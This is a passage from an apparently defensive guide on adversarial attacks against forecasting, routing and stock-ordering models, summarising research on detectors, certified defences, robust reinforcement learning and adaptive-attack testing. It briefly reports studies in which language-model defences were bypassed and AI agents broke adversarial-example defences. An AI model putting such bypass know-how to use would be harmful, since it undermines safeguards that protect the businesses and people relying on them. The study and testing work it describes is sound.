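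An attacker who also tried to keep the suspicion score low raised the error for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. That is still below the 14.2 mph without detection, but most of the benefit of detection is lost. The attacked error also rose from 5.1 to 23.8 mph as the number of search rounds increased from 10 to 80. Zhang takes this steady rise as evidence that the defence doesn't merely confuse the attacker's search. It also means that a longer attack on VetTraffic can cause larger errors than those in the table, which come from 40 rounds.

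In the freeway example from the first section, VetTraffic raised the forecast from 53.9 to 60.3 mph, so the trip looked 13% longer instead of 26%. The false readings were detectable partly because they changed too smoothly.

The upstream and downstream comparisons suit road speeds best. On the vehicle counts in PeMS-D4, a plain detector without them did slightly better, with an error of 31.2 compared with 32.1. Sales have no equivalent of traffic flowing from one sensor to the next, so a retailer would need to use relations it knows hold, such as the one between deliveries, sales and stock, and measure how often unaltered records break them.

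### Comparing forecasts from parts of the same window

A company that rents a forecaster through an online service can still use a check based on the forecasts themselves. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, built one for forecasters based on large language models or trained in a similar way. These models accept windows of different lengths, so the detector can work as follows:

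1. Split the window into parts, for example the odd and even readings.
2. Make a separate forecast from each part.
3. Calculate the correlation between the forecasts.
4. Raise an alarm if it falls below a threshold.

The researchers set the detector's threshold using clean windows, so that it would wrongly reject about 1% of them. They tested three models, TimeGPT, TimeLLM and TimesFM, on transformer temperatures and on electricity data from Illinois and Romania. The attacker could only query the models. The detector missed between 0% and 8.7% of attacked windows and wrongly flagged between 0% and 7.2% of clean ones. The samples were small, and in one test with 66 clean and 66 attacked windows, a single mistake changed the miss rate or the false-alarm rate by 1.5 percentage points.

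On the Illinois data with TimesFM, the detector also caught at least 99% of attacks by someone with full access to the model, but it wrongly flagged 3.9% of clean windows. At those rates, if five of 10,000 series were falsified, about 1% of alarms would be real. On the transformer data, a stricter threshold lowered the share of missed attacks from 8.7% to 2.9% but raised false alarms from 1.9% to 5.8%.

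Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the method can't predict how the defender will split the window. They also tried an attack that altered only 40% of readings, and the detector missed 1% of those windows. But they did not test an attack designed to keep the forecasts in agreement. Such an attack looks easy, because if someone raises every reading by 10%, the odd and even readings rise together and both forecasts will probably be too high by a similar amount. A false, gradual decline in sales could go undetected for the same reason.

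The method needs a change before it can work on daily sales. Suppose a shop sells 100 cartons on six days of the week and 200 on Saturdays. If the detector splits the window into alternate days, Saturdays fall at different positions in the two halves. Even two perfect forecasts then have a correlation of −0.17, far below the experiments' lowest threshold of 0.69. Splitting a 56-day window into alternate weeks would fix this, but a real one-week promotion would still appear in only one half and could set off a false alarm.

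### A guarantee for the alarm itself

Attackers can target the detector as well as the forecaster, either to hide a false reading or to make the detector flag a true one so that the company discards it. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) offers a certificate against both attacks. It guarantees that the detector's decision on a window will not change as long as the alteration stays within a stated limit, but it does not limit how far the forecast can move.

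The method applies randomized smoothing, described in the previous section, to the detector's anomaly score, but takes the median over 1,000 noisy copies instead of the average. If the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5, an attack of Euclidean size r = 0.5 can move the median no further than the 16th or 84th percentile of the original scores, because Φ(−r/σ) is 0.16 and Φ(r/σ) is 0.84. If the 16th percentile is above the alarm threshold, no attack of that size can prevent the alarm.

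Euclidean distance treats a small delay as a large change. If a promotion adds 100 cartons on Friday in one series and on Saturday in another, the distance between them is 141. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first matches each reading with similar readings at nearby times, so it gives a distance of zero. Liu and colleagues wanted a guarantee in terms of this distance. For each reading, they calculate the slack, meaning how far it could move and still be within the range of readings up to four steps away. With R as the square root of the summed squared slacks and M as the largest slack, the guaranteed DTW distance is

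e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and 0 otherwise

This formula appears to overstate the guarantee. With 50 readings, a slack of 0.1 each and r = 1.2, R is 0.71 and the formula gives 0.87. The proof assumes that the attacker puts all the change beyond the slack into a single reading. If the attacker instead moves all 50 readings by 0.17 each, the total change is still 1.2, but the lower bound on the DTW distance is only 0.49. In general, the argument supports a guarantee of r − R. Using r − R does not change the share of windows with some guarantee, because both expressions are positive only when r exceeds R.

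The share of verdicts that came with a guarantee ranged from 11% to almost 100% across three detectors and eight data sets, which included spacecraft, server and water measurements. A detector with a high share can still perform badly, because guaranteed verdicts can be wrong. On credit-card data, one detector's F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003 after smoothing, even though 99.9% of its verdicts came with a guarantee.

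Smoothing did help in experiments with attacks larger than the certificates covered. The figures below are F1 scores for a detector called COUTA.

| Data | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, Euclidean certificate | Attacked, DTW certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Servers | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1, a single series | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

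Liu and colleagues use a "point-adjusted" score, which by the usual definition counts a whole abnormal stretch as detected if the detector flags any reading in it. A detector that noticed a ten-day falsification only on the tenth day would get full credit, even though the shop might already have placed its order.

The certificate would rarely apply to daily sales. In the shop with busy Saturdays, every day is within four days of a Saturday, so every reading has a large slack. If the retailer scales the sales to a standard deviation of 1, each slack is about 2.9, and R for a 50-day window is about 20. Noise of 0.5 can't support an r anywhere near that. Removing the weekly pattern first would help, as long as the attacker can't influence how it is estimated.

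### What to do with a flagged reading

Cutting an order automatically after an alarm can cost more than the attack. Suppose the detector flags a jump in sales, and the shop will need 1,500 cartons if the jump is real and 1,000 if it is false. Each unsold carton costs 2 and each missing one 8, as in the ordering example from the first section. Ordering 1,500 when the jump is false costs 1,000, while ordering 1,000 when it is real costs 4,000. The shop should therefore place the smaller order only if the chance of falsification is above 80%. In the base-rate example, that chance was only 4% after an alarm. If the two unit costs were swapped, the cut-off would be 20%, which is still well above 4%.

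Staff can check each flagged record by hand, but 100 alarms at five minutes each take more than eight hours. They could check only the flagged forecasts that would change a large order and let the others through. Rejecting a reading leaves a gap that the company has to fill, and repairing the reading may remove a genuine change along with the false one.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an electricity forecasting system that combines detection with repair and human review. Its detector has six parts that check the calendar, the forecast and the model's reactions, among other things. One useful technique splits the input window in two, forecasts the later half from the earlier half, and compares the forecast with the actual readings, so the detector can measure forecast error without waiting for new readings. A coordinating program weighs the six results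 and accepts or rejects the window.

With TimeLLM, the best version of the detector had F1 scores between 0.92 and 1.00 on three data sets and two attacks. With TimesFM, it scored only about 0.78 on two of the data sets under one attack. That is not far above 0.67, the score for rejecting every window, since half of the test windows were attacked. The detector had also trained on labelled examples of the same two attacks. Training the coordinator by reinforcement learning added little. In one comparison, the coordinator scored 0.965 and an ordinary supervised network scored 0.951. The coordinator caught 96.2% of attacks in that comparison and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean windows. At those rates, if five of 10,000 series were falsified, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

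The system repairs a rejected window by separating the slow trend from faster fluctuations and shrinking the fluctuations. It uses a similar clean window from the same customer to decide how much to shrink them. If it finds none similar enough, it skips the repair and uses a simple forecast that assumes recent demand will continue. This precaution reduced the share of repairs that made the forecast more than 1% worse, from 5.4% to 2.1%.

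The repair reduced the inputs' distance from the clean ones by between 35% and 83% on the researchers' error measure, but the repaired inputs were often still far off. Replacing a whole window with its true average would score 1 on this measure. After repair, the average scores on the two regional data sets were between 1.6 and 1.9, which is worse than that simple replacement. Scores on the third data set were far higher, perhaps because some customers' readings hardly vary, which inflates the measure. The improvement in forecasts also varied. Under one attack on electricity data from 12 US regions or companies, repair reduced the forecast error caused by the attack by 50% for TimeLLM but only 10% for TimesFM.

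Because the repair leaves the slow trend unchanged, it would probably let through a false decline in sales like the one Naveiro designed. If the fallback uses the newest readings, it may carry the false figure forward, so the company should base it on the last verified readings.

The audit part of Shi and colleagues' system uses Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to read device logs and report possible attacks. Each report must cite a time, a device and a log line, and a program discards any report whose citation does not match the log. People decide what to do about the rest. On simulated power-grid logs covering 30 days, the assistant found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts, while fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised eight false alerts. The assistant had a list of the four possible attack types and worked examples, which a company facing a new kind of fraud would lack.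 When the researchers cut off a quarter of each log, it found only about two thirds of the attacks.

A retailer could use such an audit to trace who changed a sales record and from which account. An unusual login is often better evidence of tampering than an unusual sales figure, which a genuine surge in demand could also cause.

### Telling an attack from a promotion, a strike or panic buying

A detector that uses only sales figures can't distinguish a real promotion from a perfect imitation, because identical figures give the same result. It can detect a fake promotion only if the attacker makes a mistake or the detector also has records that the attacker can't alter.

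Zhang's experiments include the most direct test of this problem. VetTraffic flagged 62% to 100% of attacks and none of the slowest quarter of clean inputs. That is a good result for everyday congestion, but the slowest quarter of ordinary traffic is mostly familiar. A sudden crash or road closure may make a sensor disagree with its neighbours just as a false reading does, and Zhang acknowledges that the detector could flag a real event with the same features as an attack.

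Shi and colleagues' repair method also performed worst during rare events, which tests on ordinary weeks would not have revealed. In ordinary conditions, it reduced input error by 62% and made 2.1% of repaired forecasts worse. During rare events, it reduced the error by 29% and made 9.7% of forecasts worse, even though the system skipped repair on almost half of the windows.

Different events leave different evidence outside the main series:

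| Event | What the main series shows | What could confirm it | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | One product jumps on planned dates | Till prices and payments | A supplier's plan for a promotion that it later withdraws |
| Strike | Many deliveries run late at once | Warehouse gate scans and other carriers' times | A false delay notice during a real strike |
| Panic buying | Many products and shops jump without a plan | Payments and stock counts | Real purchases that the buyer means to return |

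A promotion plan alone is weak evidence because the supplier helps write it. Payments are stronger evidence, but checking them can't expose the rival described earlier, who really buys 400 cartons and later returns them. Charging for returns would do more against that attack than a detector would.

Panic buying is especially hard to distinguish from an attack because it is unplanned and may be unlike anything in the retailer's records. Comparing each product with its own sales history will flag thousands of series at once, just when staff have the least time to investigate. The pattern across products and shops can help narrow down the cause. A rival with a limited budget can't easily fake a surge in toilet paper, pasta and tinned food in every shop, although an insider with access to the central database can. The retailer could check the surge as a single event against payment records from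 a few shops, instead of reviewing thousands of alarms separately.

If demand stays at a new level, the detector has to adapt or it will keep raising alarms. Ma and colleagues let theirs update its threshold with each window it accepted, which reduced missed attacks from 6.8% to 3.9% in one test but raised false alarms from 1.0% to 2.9%. An attacker could gradually loosen the threshold by feeding in slightly odd windows that pass. A retailer can make this harder by updating the detector only with records that payments or stock counts have confirmed.

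## Protecting routing and stock-ordering models

Some companies let a model choose stock orders or delivery routes, rather than only forecast demand or travel times. Each choice changes the conditions for the next one, so the damage from false data can build up.

Suppose a shop sells 100 cartons of oat milk a day. Every evening, its ordering model reads the stock figure and orders enough to start the next day with 300. If a hacker makes the database show 300 every evening, the model orders nothing. The true stock falls to 200, then 100, then zero, so the shelf is empty on the fourth day. The till then records no sales, so a model that also reads recent sales may order even less.

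This feedback can also limit the damage. If the hacker falsifies only the first evening's figure, the model reads the true stock of 100 on the second evening and orders 200 before any customer goes without. To do lasting harm, an attacker therefore has to keep hiding the results of the model's earlier decisions.

### Measuring a route planner on altered problems

Many learned route planners build a route one stop at a time. They usually train by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out routes, receives a higher reward for shorter ones, and adjusts its parameters to make good choices more likely. Researchers call each problem, such as one day's list of customers and their locations, an instance. An adversarial instance is one that somebody has altered to make the planner do badly. The usual measure is the optimality gap:

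gap = (length of the planner's route − length of the best route) / length of the best route

A planner's route has to be compared with the best route for the altered instance. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after small changes to its pixels, but an extra customer changes the right answer to a routing problem. Suppose a lorry visits four places at the corners of a square with sides of 10 km, so the best round trip is 40 km. A new customer then appears 12 km south of the middle of the southern side, 13 km from each of the two nearest corners. The best round trip now replaces the southern side with two legs of 13 km, for a total of 56 km. A planner that finds this route has made no mistake, although the route is 40% longer than the old one. If the planner instead visits the new customer between the two western corners, the route is 65.6 km long, which is 17% longer than the new best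 route and 64% longer than the old one.

Solving every altered instance from scratch can take too long. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a shortcut for added customers. For two neighbouring stops P and Q on the old best route, calculate

detour = distance(P, new) + distance(new, Q) − distance(P, Q)

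If the detour to the customer is shorter between P and Q than between any other pair of stops, the new best route is the old one with the customer inserted between P and Q. In the example, this detour is 16 km and the next shortest, between diagonally opposite corners, is 21.4 km, so the new best route can be found this way.

Geisler and colleagues then searched for the most harmful places to add five stops to 20-stop tours. The additions pushed one learned planner's gap above 2%. For comparison, a simple rule of thumb called "farthest insertion" has a gap of 2.3% on unaltered tours. The researchers tried adversarial training only on a logic problem, where it raised accuracy under attack from 50% to 54% in one test.

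### Training three planners together

Moving existing customers can do far more damage. In *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) attacked a planner called POMO on tours of 100 stops and did not limit the changes to ones too small to notice. POMO's gap rose from 0.144% to 35.8%. Ordinary adversarial training cut the gap on altered tours to 0.33% but more than doubled the gap on unaltered ones.

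Their own method trains several planners so that each can specialise:

1. Start with three copies of a planner that has already trained on ordinary instances.
2. Alter each instance to defeat each copy. Make one more version by repeatedly attacking whichever copy currently finds the shortest route.
3. Use a separate network, the router, to share out the clean and altered instances, with the same number for each copy. The router receives a reward when the best of the three routes gets shorter.
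4. After training, drop the router. All three planners solve each new problem, and the company uses the shortest route.

The table shows average gaps for 100 stops. In the delivery problems, customers order different amounts and each vehicle has a limited capacity.

| Planner | Single tour, clean | Single tour, altered | Deliveries, clean | Deliveries, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.144% | 35.8% | 1.21% | 3.98% |
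| One, adversarial training | 0.365% | 0.330% | 1.46% | 0.94% |
| Three, adversarial training | 0.255% | 0.243% | 1.26% | 0.81% |
| Three, trained together | 0.118% | 0.217% | 1.07% | 0.77% |

Adversarial training itself provides most of the protection. Training the planners together mainly keeps adversarial training from worsening performance on clean problems. Training them together also helped on tours with unfamiliar layouts, where in one test the gap fell from 0.471% for the ordinary planner to 0.193%.

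The test may overstate how well the groups of three planners perform under attack. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, each altered instance came from an attack on a single planner, but the score used the best of three routes. Attacking whichever planner was doing best, as in training, would have been a harder test.

A company may not need a robust learned planner. The traditional solver Concorde, which supplied the best routes for comparison, solved all 1,000 altered tours of 100 stops in 0.3 minutes, about as long as the three learned planners took. The traditional solver HGS took 14.6 minutes to solve 1,000 altered delivery problems, compared with 0.3 minutes for the learned planners. A carrier with a few hundred routes a day could run such a solver alongside its learned planner and use the shorter route.

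More recent work covers planners that balance several goals, such as cost and delivery time. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, create hard instances for each weighting of the goals. As a defence, they train the planner further on a mix of these instances and clean ones. If a planner is training with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the method also tries nearby weights, such as 0.65 and 0.35, and trains on those that give the worst result. They report better results on hard instances and on unfamiliar layouts. However, they generate the hard instances once, from the original planner, so these may become less demanding as the planner improves.

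### A perfect route for a false order

The altered problems in these studies are hard but contain no false data. Zhou and colleagues say their "attacker" is only a way to find problems that a model solves badly, and that routing may have no deliberate attacker.

Deception is a different problem. Suppose the customer south of the square does not exist, and a rival placed the order. The best planner in the world would return the 56 km route, with a gap of zero, and the lorry would drive 16 km for nothing. The optimality gap doesn't measure this harm, which is

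true cost of the route chosen from false data − true cost of the best route for the real customers

Training on hard instances can't reduce the harm from falsified input data, because the planner's answer is correct for the data it received. For example, if someone changes an order from 20 pallets to two, any planner may assign it to a lorry without room for all 20.

The carrier has to check the data instead. It could use the detour formula to choose which orders to check, for instance by having a dispatcher confirm any new address that adds more than 10 km to a route. False orders close to the existing route would pass this check, but each would add little driving.

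A rival could also place five real orders at awkward addresses. A less robust planner might then lose another 2% or so, but the carrier's main extra cost would be driving to five more stops, which delivery charges can cover.

### Four ways to attack an ordering model

An ordering model can also use reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward, to learn a rule called a policy. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things an attacker can change. The examples apply these categories to a shop.

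| What the attacker changes | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | A thief removes stock | A stock count |
| The observation | A hacker raises the stock figure in the database | A stock count |
| The action | An insider changes the order after the model has chosen it | Comparing the model's output with the order sent |
| The reward | An insider falsifies the profit figures from which the model learns | An audit of the accounts |

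McMahan and colleagues show that standard reinforcement learning can find the best attack, so a defender can't rely on the attack being too hard to compute. To find the best defence, they model a game in which the defender chooses a policy first and the attacker responds to it.

An attacker can mislead a model without falsifying any records. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a simulated warehouse in which one model learns how much to order while the attacker controls demand. The attacker creates real demand to teach the model a chosen rule, such as buying nothing when stock is above a certain level. The main obstacle for the attacker is the cost of creating that demand, as with the rival's real purchases described earlier.

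### Preparing for uncertain demand

Robust reinforcement learning often prepares a policy for real changes in its environment, which is a different problem from false data about that environment. Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a warehouse that orders up to eight units a month and can hold 16. During training, every monthly demand from zero to 16 was equally likely. The robust policy learned to do as well as possible under the worst demand distribution within a set distance of this uniform one. The researchers then made two neighbouring demand levels more likely. In one setting, the chance that customers wanted zero or one unit rose from 12% to 34%.

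The ordinary policy earned more when demand had changed little, but the robust policy did better after larger changes. A retailer using the robust policy would therefore earn less in normal months, as it would with adversarial training.

The result may not carry over to a profitable shop, because the warehouse should never order anything under the costs printed in the paper. A unit costs 1 to order and 3 a month to hold, and sells for 5. If the warehouse can't meet the whole month's demand, it sells nothing and pays a penalty of 15. Under the training demand, a manager who never orders loses about 14.1 a month. A manager who starts every month with 16 units would lose 16, and one who starts with any number in between would also lose more than 14.1.

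The policy also always receives the true stock level. A policy that copes well with unusual demand could still stop ordering if a hacker changed its stock data to show a full warehouse.

### When the stock figure is false

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe false readings formally in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the model reads a false state ν(s) and chooses its action a from ν(s), but the next true state depends on s and a.

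Suppose an attacker swaps the readings "full" and "empty". A policy that orders only when the shelf is empty will now order only when it is full. Deciding by coin toss would work better. Zhang and colleagues prove that random choices can beat every fixed rule in some problems of this kind, and that sometimes no policy is best for every starting state.

They also prove a limit on the loss, based on how much a false reading can change the model's choice, but the limit is very loose. If the model values each later reward 1% less than the one before, the limit is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, multiplied by the greatest change in the probabilities of its actions. The loss can never exceed 200 times that reward, so the limit is informative only when those probabilities change by less than about one percentage point.

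One defence penalises the model during training for choosing different actions after similar readings. It made models more robust in games and simulated control tasks, while ordinary adversarial training often made learning unstable or helped little. The defence is less suited to stock ordering, where small differences in readings should change the action. If the true stock is ten cartons lower, the model should usually order ten more, so it has to react just as strongly to a false figure that is ten too low.

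*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) takes a more promising approach to stock ordering. Its method chooses the action with the best worst-case result across all the true states that could lie behind the reported one. It uses earlier observations and actions to rule out states that could not have occurred.

Suppose the database shows 150 cartons and an attacker could have changed the figure by up to 50, so the true stock is between 100 and 200. The shop needs 150 for the next day. As in the ordering example from the first section, each unsold carton costs 2 and each missing one 8. Ordering 30 cartons gives the lowest worst-case cost, 160.

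Suppose staff counted 180 cartons the night before, nothing has arrived since, and payment records show that between 60 and 90 have been sold. The stock must then be between 90 and 120. Combining this with the range implied by the reported figure narrows it to 100–120. The safest order becomes 46, and the worst-case cost falls to 32. If the database had shown 250, the two ranges would not have overlapped, and the shop would know that at least one record or assumption was wrong.

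The calculation protects the shop only if the count and payments are correct and the attacker is limited to 50 cartons. Sun and Zheng leave open how a strong attacker might manipulate the model's estimate of the true state. They tested the method on grid puzzles and video games, so its value for stock control has not been shown.

### False messages between distributors

Distributors can order more accurately if they share what customers are requesting, but a dishonest or hacked distributor can then mislead the others. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a certified defence against this and tests it on a simulated market with ten distributors, three products and 300 buyers.

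Each distributor receives nine messages. The researchers train its policy to choose an order from the distributor's own records and any two of these messages. After training, the policy proposes an order for each of the 36 possible pairs, and the distributor orders the median proposed quantity of each product.

If two of the nine senders lie, 15 of the 36 pairs contain at least one false message and 21 contain none. The honest pairs are in the majority, so the median must lie between their lowest and highest proposals. If those range from 90 to 115 cartons, the attacker can't push the order outside that range. With three dishonest senders, only 15 of the 36 pairs are honest, and the guarantee no longer holds. A policy that read one message at a time could withstand four dishonest senders, but each proposal would use less information.

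Sun and colleagues tested attacks that swapped, shuffled or reversed demand figures, and an attacker that learned which messages did the most damage. The undefended distributor's reward dropped sharply, and under strong attacks it was sometimes lower than that of a distributor that ignored all messages. Adversarial training did no better than no defence. With the median defence, one or two dishonest senders had little effect, and even with three, the distributor did better than the undefended one.

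The simulation suits this defence unusually well because buyers choose a distributor at random, so all ten see samples of the same demand. Real distributors often serve different regions. If a heatwave raises sales in one region, only one honest message may reflect the increase, and the median will barely change. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls few senders. If five distributors use the same hacked data feed, they count as five false senders. A false figure for the distributor's own stock affects all 36 proposals, so the median offers no protection.

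### Limiting how fast an order can change

A company can also limit how much its orders change, whatever model produces them. Suppose a shop orders 200 cartons a week and allows each order to differ from the previous one by at most 10%. A false report can't cut the next order below 180. But if demand really rises to 300, the shop takes five weeks to catch up, ordering 220, 242, 266, 293 and then 300.

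If the shop has no spare stock, it misses about 179 sales in that time, which costs it 1,432. If a false report would otherwise cut one order to 100 cartons while customers still wanted 200, the limit reduces the shortage from 100 cartons to 20 and saves 640. The limit therefore saves money overall only if false cuts of this size happen more than about 2.2 times as often as true rises of this size, assuming the model would otherwise have followed the rise at once.

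The limit also works poorly against a patient attacker. If the false reports continue, the order falls below 100 cartons in the seventh week. The limit then slows the recovery after the attack ends. Getting from 100 cartons back to 200 takes eight weeks, during which the shop misses about 356 more sales. Staff therefore need a way to lift the limit once they know the true figures.

An attacker could also stay within such a rule from the start. In Naveiro's supermarket example, a 10% limit would have blocked the single cut from 136 units to 116, but three successive cuts of about 5% would reach the same level.

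The shop could prevent this gradual decline by measuring the limit from the last verified order instead of last week's order. With a verified order of 200, the model could not go below 180 or above 220 without a new check. The shop could also allow larger increases than cuts if missing sales cost more than surplus stock. A limit of 50% on increases would let the model follow the rise to 300 immediately. A false report could then create at most 100 surplus cartons in the first week, which would cost 200. For fresh fish, where surplus costs more, the tighter limit should apply to increases.

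### Stock counts and human approval

Physical counts are the most direct defence against a false stock figure, because a hacker with access to the database can't use it to add stock to the shelf. But random counts are slow to find a small attack. If someone falsifies the figures for five of 10,000 products and staff count 50 random products each day, they will take about 40 days on average to find the first false figure, whereas the oat-milk shelf in the opening example was empty on the fourth day.

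A shop can improve its stock counts by prioritizing products that normally sell every day but have stopped selling, although the database shows plenty of stock. It can also prioritize products whose next order would be unusually large or small. These checks also find ordinary miscounts, so they are worth doing even without an attack. They don't detect false sales forecasts or invented supplier delays.

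Human approval is useful only if the person checks the order against information the attacker can't change. A manager who sees the same false stock figure as the model will probably approve the bad order. To verify a supplier's delay notice, the manager should call a number already on file, because an attacker may have supplied the one in the notice. Employees who can edit stock records should not approve orders based on those records.

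Approval and order limits work best together. When the model wants to raise an order from 200 to 300, the shop can order 220 immediately and hold the other 80 until someone has checked payments or counted the shelf. If the check takes a day and the rise is real, part of the order is delayed by a day, but the shop avoids four weeks of shortages. If the model proposes a cut to 100, the shop can order 180 and check before reducing the order further. A shop with 10,000 products could limit these checks to the changes that would cost the most if wrong.

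None of the experiments described here tested order limits, stock counts or human approval against an attacker. A retailer would therefore have to test them on its own past orders, including weeks with real promotions and shortages.

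## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

A defence that stops one attack may fail against another. In the earlier sales example, trimming removed two false values of 200 but made two values of 104 more harmful. The most important test therefore uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

### Defences that broke under adaptive attacks

Most of the evidence comes from models that classify images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting altered inputs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. Models trained with the other two, both forms of adversarial training, classified only 47% and 15%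 of images correctly under attack.

Designers responded by trying adaptive attacks on their own defences, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defences they selected, although nearly every one came with such tests. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common mistake among designers was to reuse an attack that had broken an older defence without adjusting it to the new one.

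In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve language-model defences, most of them in more than 90% of attempts, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero. They add that researchers have repeatedly broken defences against poisoning and backdoors too.

None of these studies tested attacks on a forecasting model, and the researchers chose which defences to examine, so the results don't show what share of forecasting defences would fail. But anyone defending a forecasting model faces the same difficulty. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

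Finding such a method may also be getting easier. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had AI agents try. One agent broke 13% of a set of real-world defences, and a stronger language model broke 21%. Language models have improved considerably since, so the current figures are probably higher. A retailer shouldn't assume that a dishonest supplier lacks the expertise to break its defence.

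### What the test attacker should know

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may rely on a secret only if the company can easily replace the secret and the attacker can't work it out from the system's responses.

An alarm threshold is a poor secret because a supplier could report delays of two, three and four days in successive weeks and see which one prompts a phone call. The list of products for each night's stock count is a better secret, because the retailer can draw a new list at random every day.

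Knowing the defence doesn't let an attacker alter more records. In a test, the person playing a supplier may therefore read the retailer's code but can falsify only the dates and plans that a real supplier writes. The retailer can then repeat the attack using a surrogate model to estimate how much an outsider could achieve without seeing the code.

Attacks designed without knowledge of the defence are still useful, because a defence that fails against one needs no further testing. The stealthy poisoning attack by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues was designed this way, so any defence that withstood it would still need testing against an attack adapted to that defence.

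A valid certificate already covers adaptive attacks within its limit, so for a certified design the retailer should test the assumptions behind the certificate. If the design uses the median of nine forecasters, the testers can falsify one record, retrain all nine, and compare them with the originals. If more than one has changed, the training data overlap and the certificate isn't valid.

### When the attack gets useless gradients

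Attacks such as PGD depend on calculating how a small change in each reading would affect the forecast error. Some defences make this calculation useless without making the forecast any harder to shift, so the attack fails and the defence looks stronger than it is. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a shop's model forecasts that tomorrow's sales will equal today's, and the shop rounds each sales figure to the nearest 10 as a defence. Today's sales are 104 cartons, so the forecast is 100. A very small change to 104 doesn't change the forecast, so the gradient is zero, PGD leaves the sales figure at 104, and the test finds no damage. But an attacker who adds two false sales raises the figure to 106 and the forecast from 100 to 110. Without the rounding, those two sales would have raised the forecast by only 2.

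Many retailers use gradient-boosted trees, which give PGD no useful gradient because a tree's forecast stays constant until a reading crosses a threshold, then jumps. Testers can instead try many false readings and keep the most harmful ones. Rounding orders to full cases causes the same problem if the attack targets the order directly.

Masking can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested models that read marks on voting papers. Some were so confident that the computer rounded the calculated responses to zero. The models looked robust to attacks that used those zeros, until the researchers changed the error measure that the attacks tried to increase.

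If a defence adds fresh random noise to every window, the response calculated from a single noisy copy may point in the wrong direction, so the attack should average the responses over many copies. Defences that process their input in many repeated steps can also make the calculated response too small or too large to be useful.

### Checking the attack first

Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues describe several signs of a faulty attack. The table adapts them to forecasters.

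| Check | What should happen | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Run more attack steps | Damage rises, then levels off | A fall suggests a faulty search; a continuing rise means the attack stopped too early |
| Allow larger changes | Damage never falls | The search is missing harmful changes |
| Compare with a black-box attack | The white-box attack does at least as much damage | Gradients are misleading the white-box attack |
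| Try thousands of random changes of the same size | They do less damage than the search | The search is stuck |
| Remove every limit on the changes | The attacker can push the forecast almost anywhere | The attack program doesn't work against this model |
| Attack the model without its defence | The attack succeeds | The test says nothing about the defence |

*Keep It Real* (2025) compared white-box and black-box attacks on image defences that compress their input. One defence resisted white-box attacks, which used its own gradients, but failed against black-box attacks, so it was weaker than the white-box results suggested. Against another, the white-box attack was the strongest or close to it, which suggests that the defence's robustness was real. However, an attack using approximate gradients sometimes did better when the permitted changes were large.

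Two forecasting results described earlier fail these checks. Anand and Pappas's PGD search did less damage than simply scaling the whole window, and Liu and colleagues' attack on electricity data did less damage with five series than with three. In both cases, the weaker result understates what an attacker could do.

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* also shows that the number of attack steps matters. The damage from attacks with a norm budget on undefended forecasters levelled off after 20 to 40 steps, but the attack on VetTraffic was still increasing the error at 80. That attack should have continued until the error stopped growing.

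Removing every limit on the attack tests the attack program itself, so testers need to take some care when the target is a forecaster. If the company caps forecasts at 300 cartons, the attack should push the forecast to 300 and no higher. If an alarm would reject extreme readings, the testers should switch it off for this check. They should also let the attack alter every input, because a sound design may limit the effect of one false figure, however large.

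Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence could pass every check on their list and still be ineffective, and that some of the strongest known defences don't pass every check. Passing them all does rule out some common mistakes. When a check fails, testers should investigate and repair the attack.

### What to measure

Suppose a retailer has 1,000 stores with an average forecast error of 10 units each. An attack raises the error at five stores to 100. The average over all stores becomes

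(995 × 10 + 5 × 100) / 1,000 = 10.45

A 4.5% increase could easily pass for an ordinary bad week, even though the error at the targeted stores is ten times as large, so testers should report the error at those stores separately.

Testers should also record the most harmful attack for each target. Suppose one attack raises the error for oat milk to 50 and leaves coffee at 10, while another does the reverse. Each attack produces an average error of 30. A real attacker would choose the more harmful attack for each product, so the average to report is 50.

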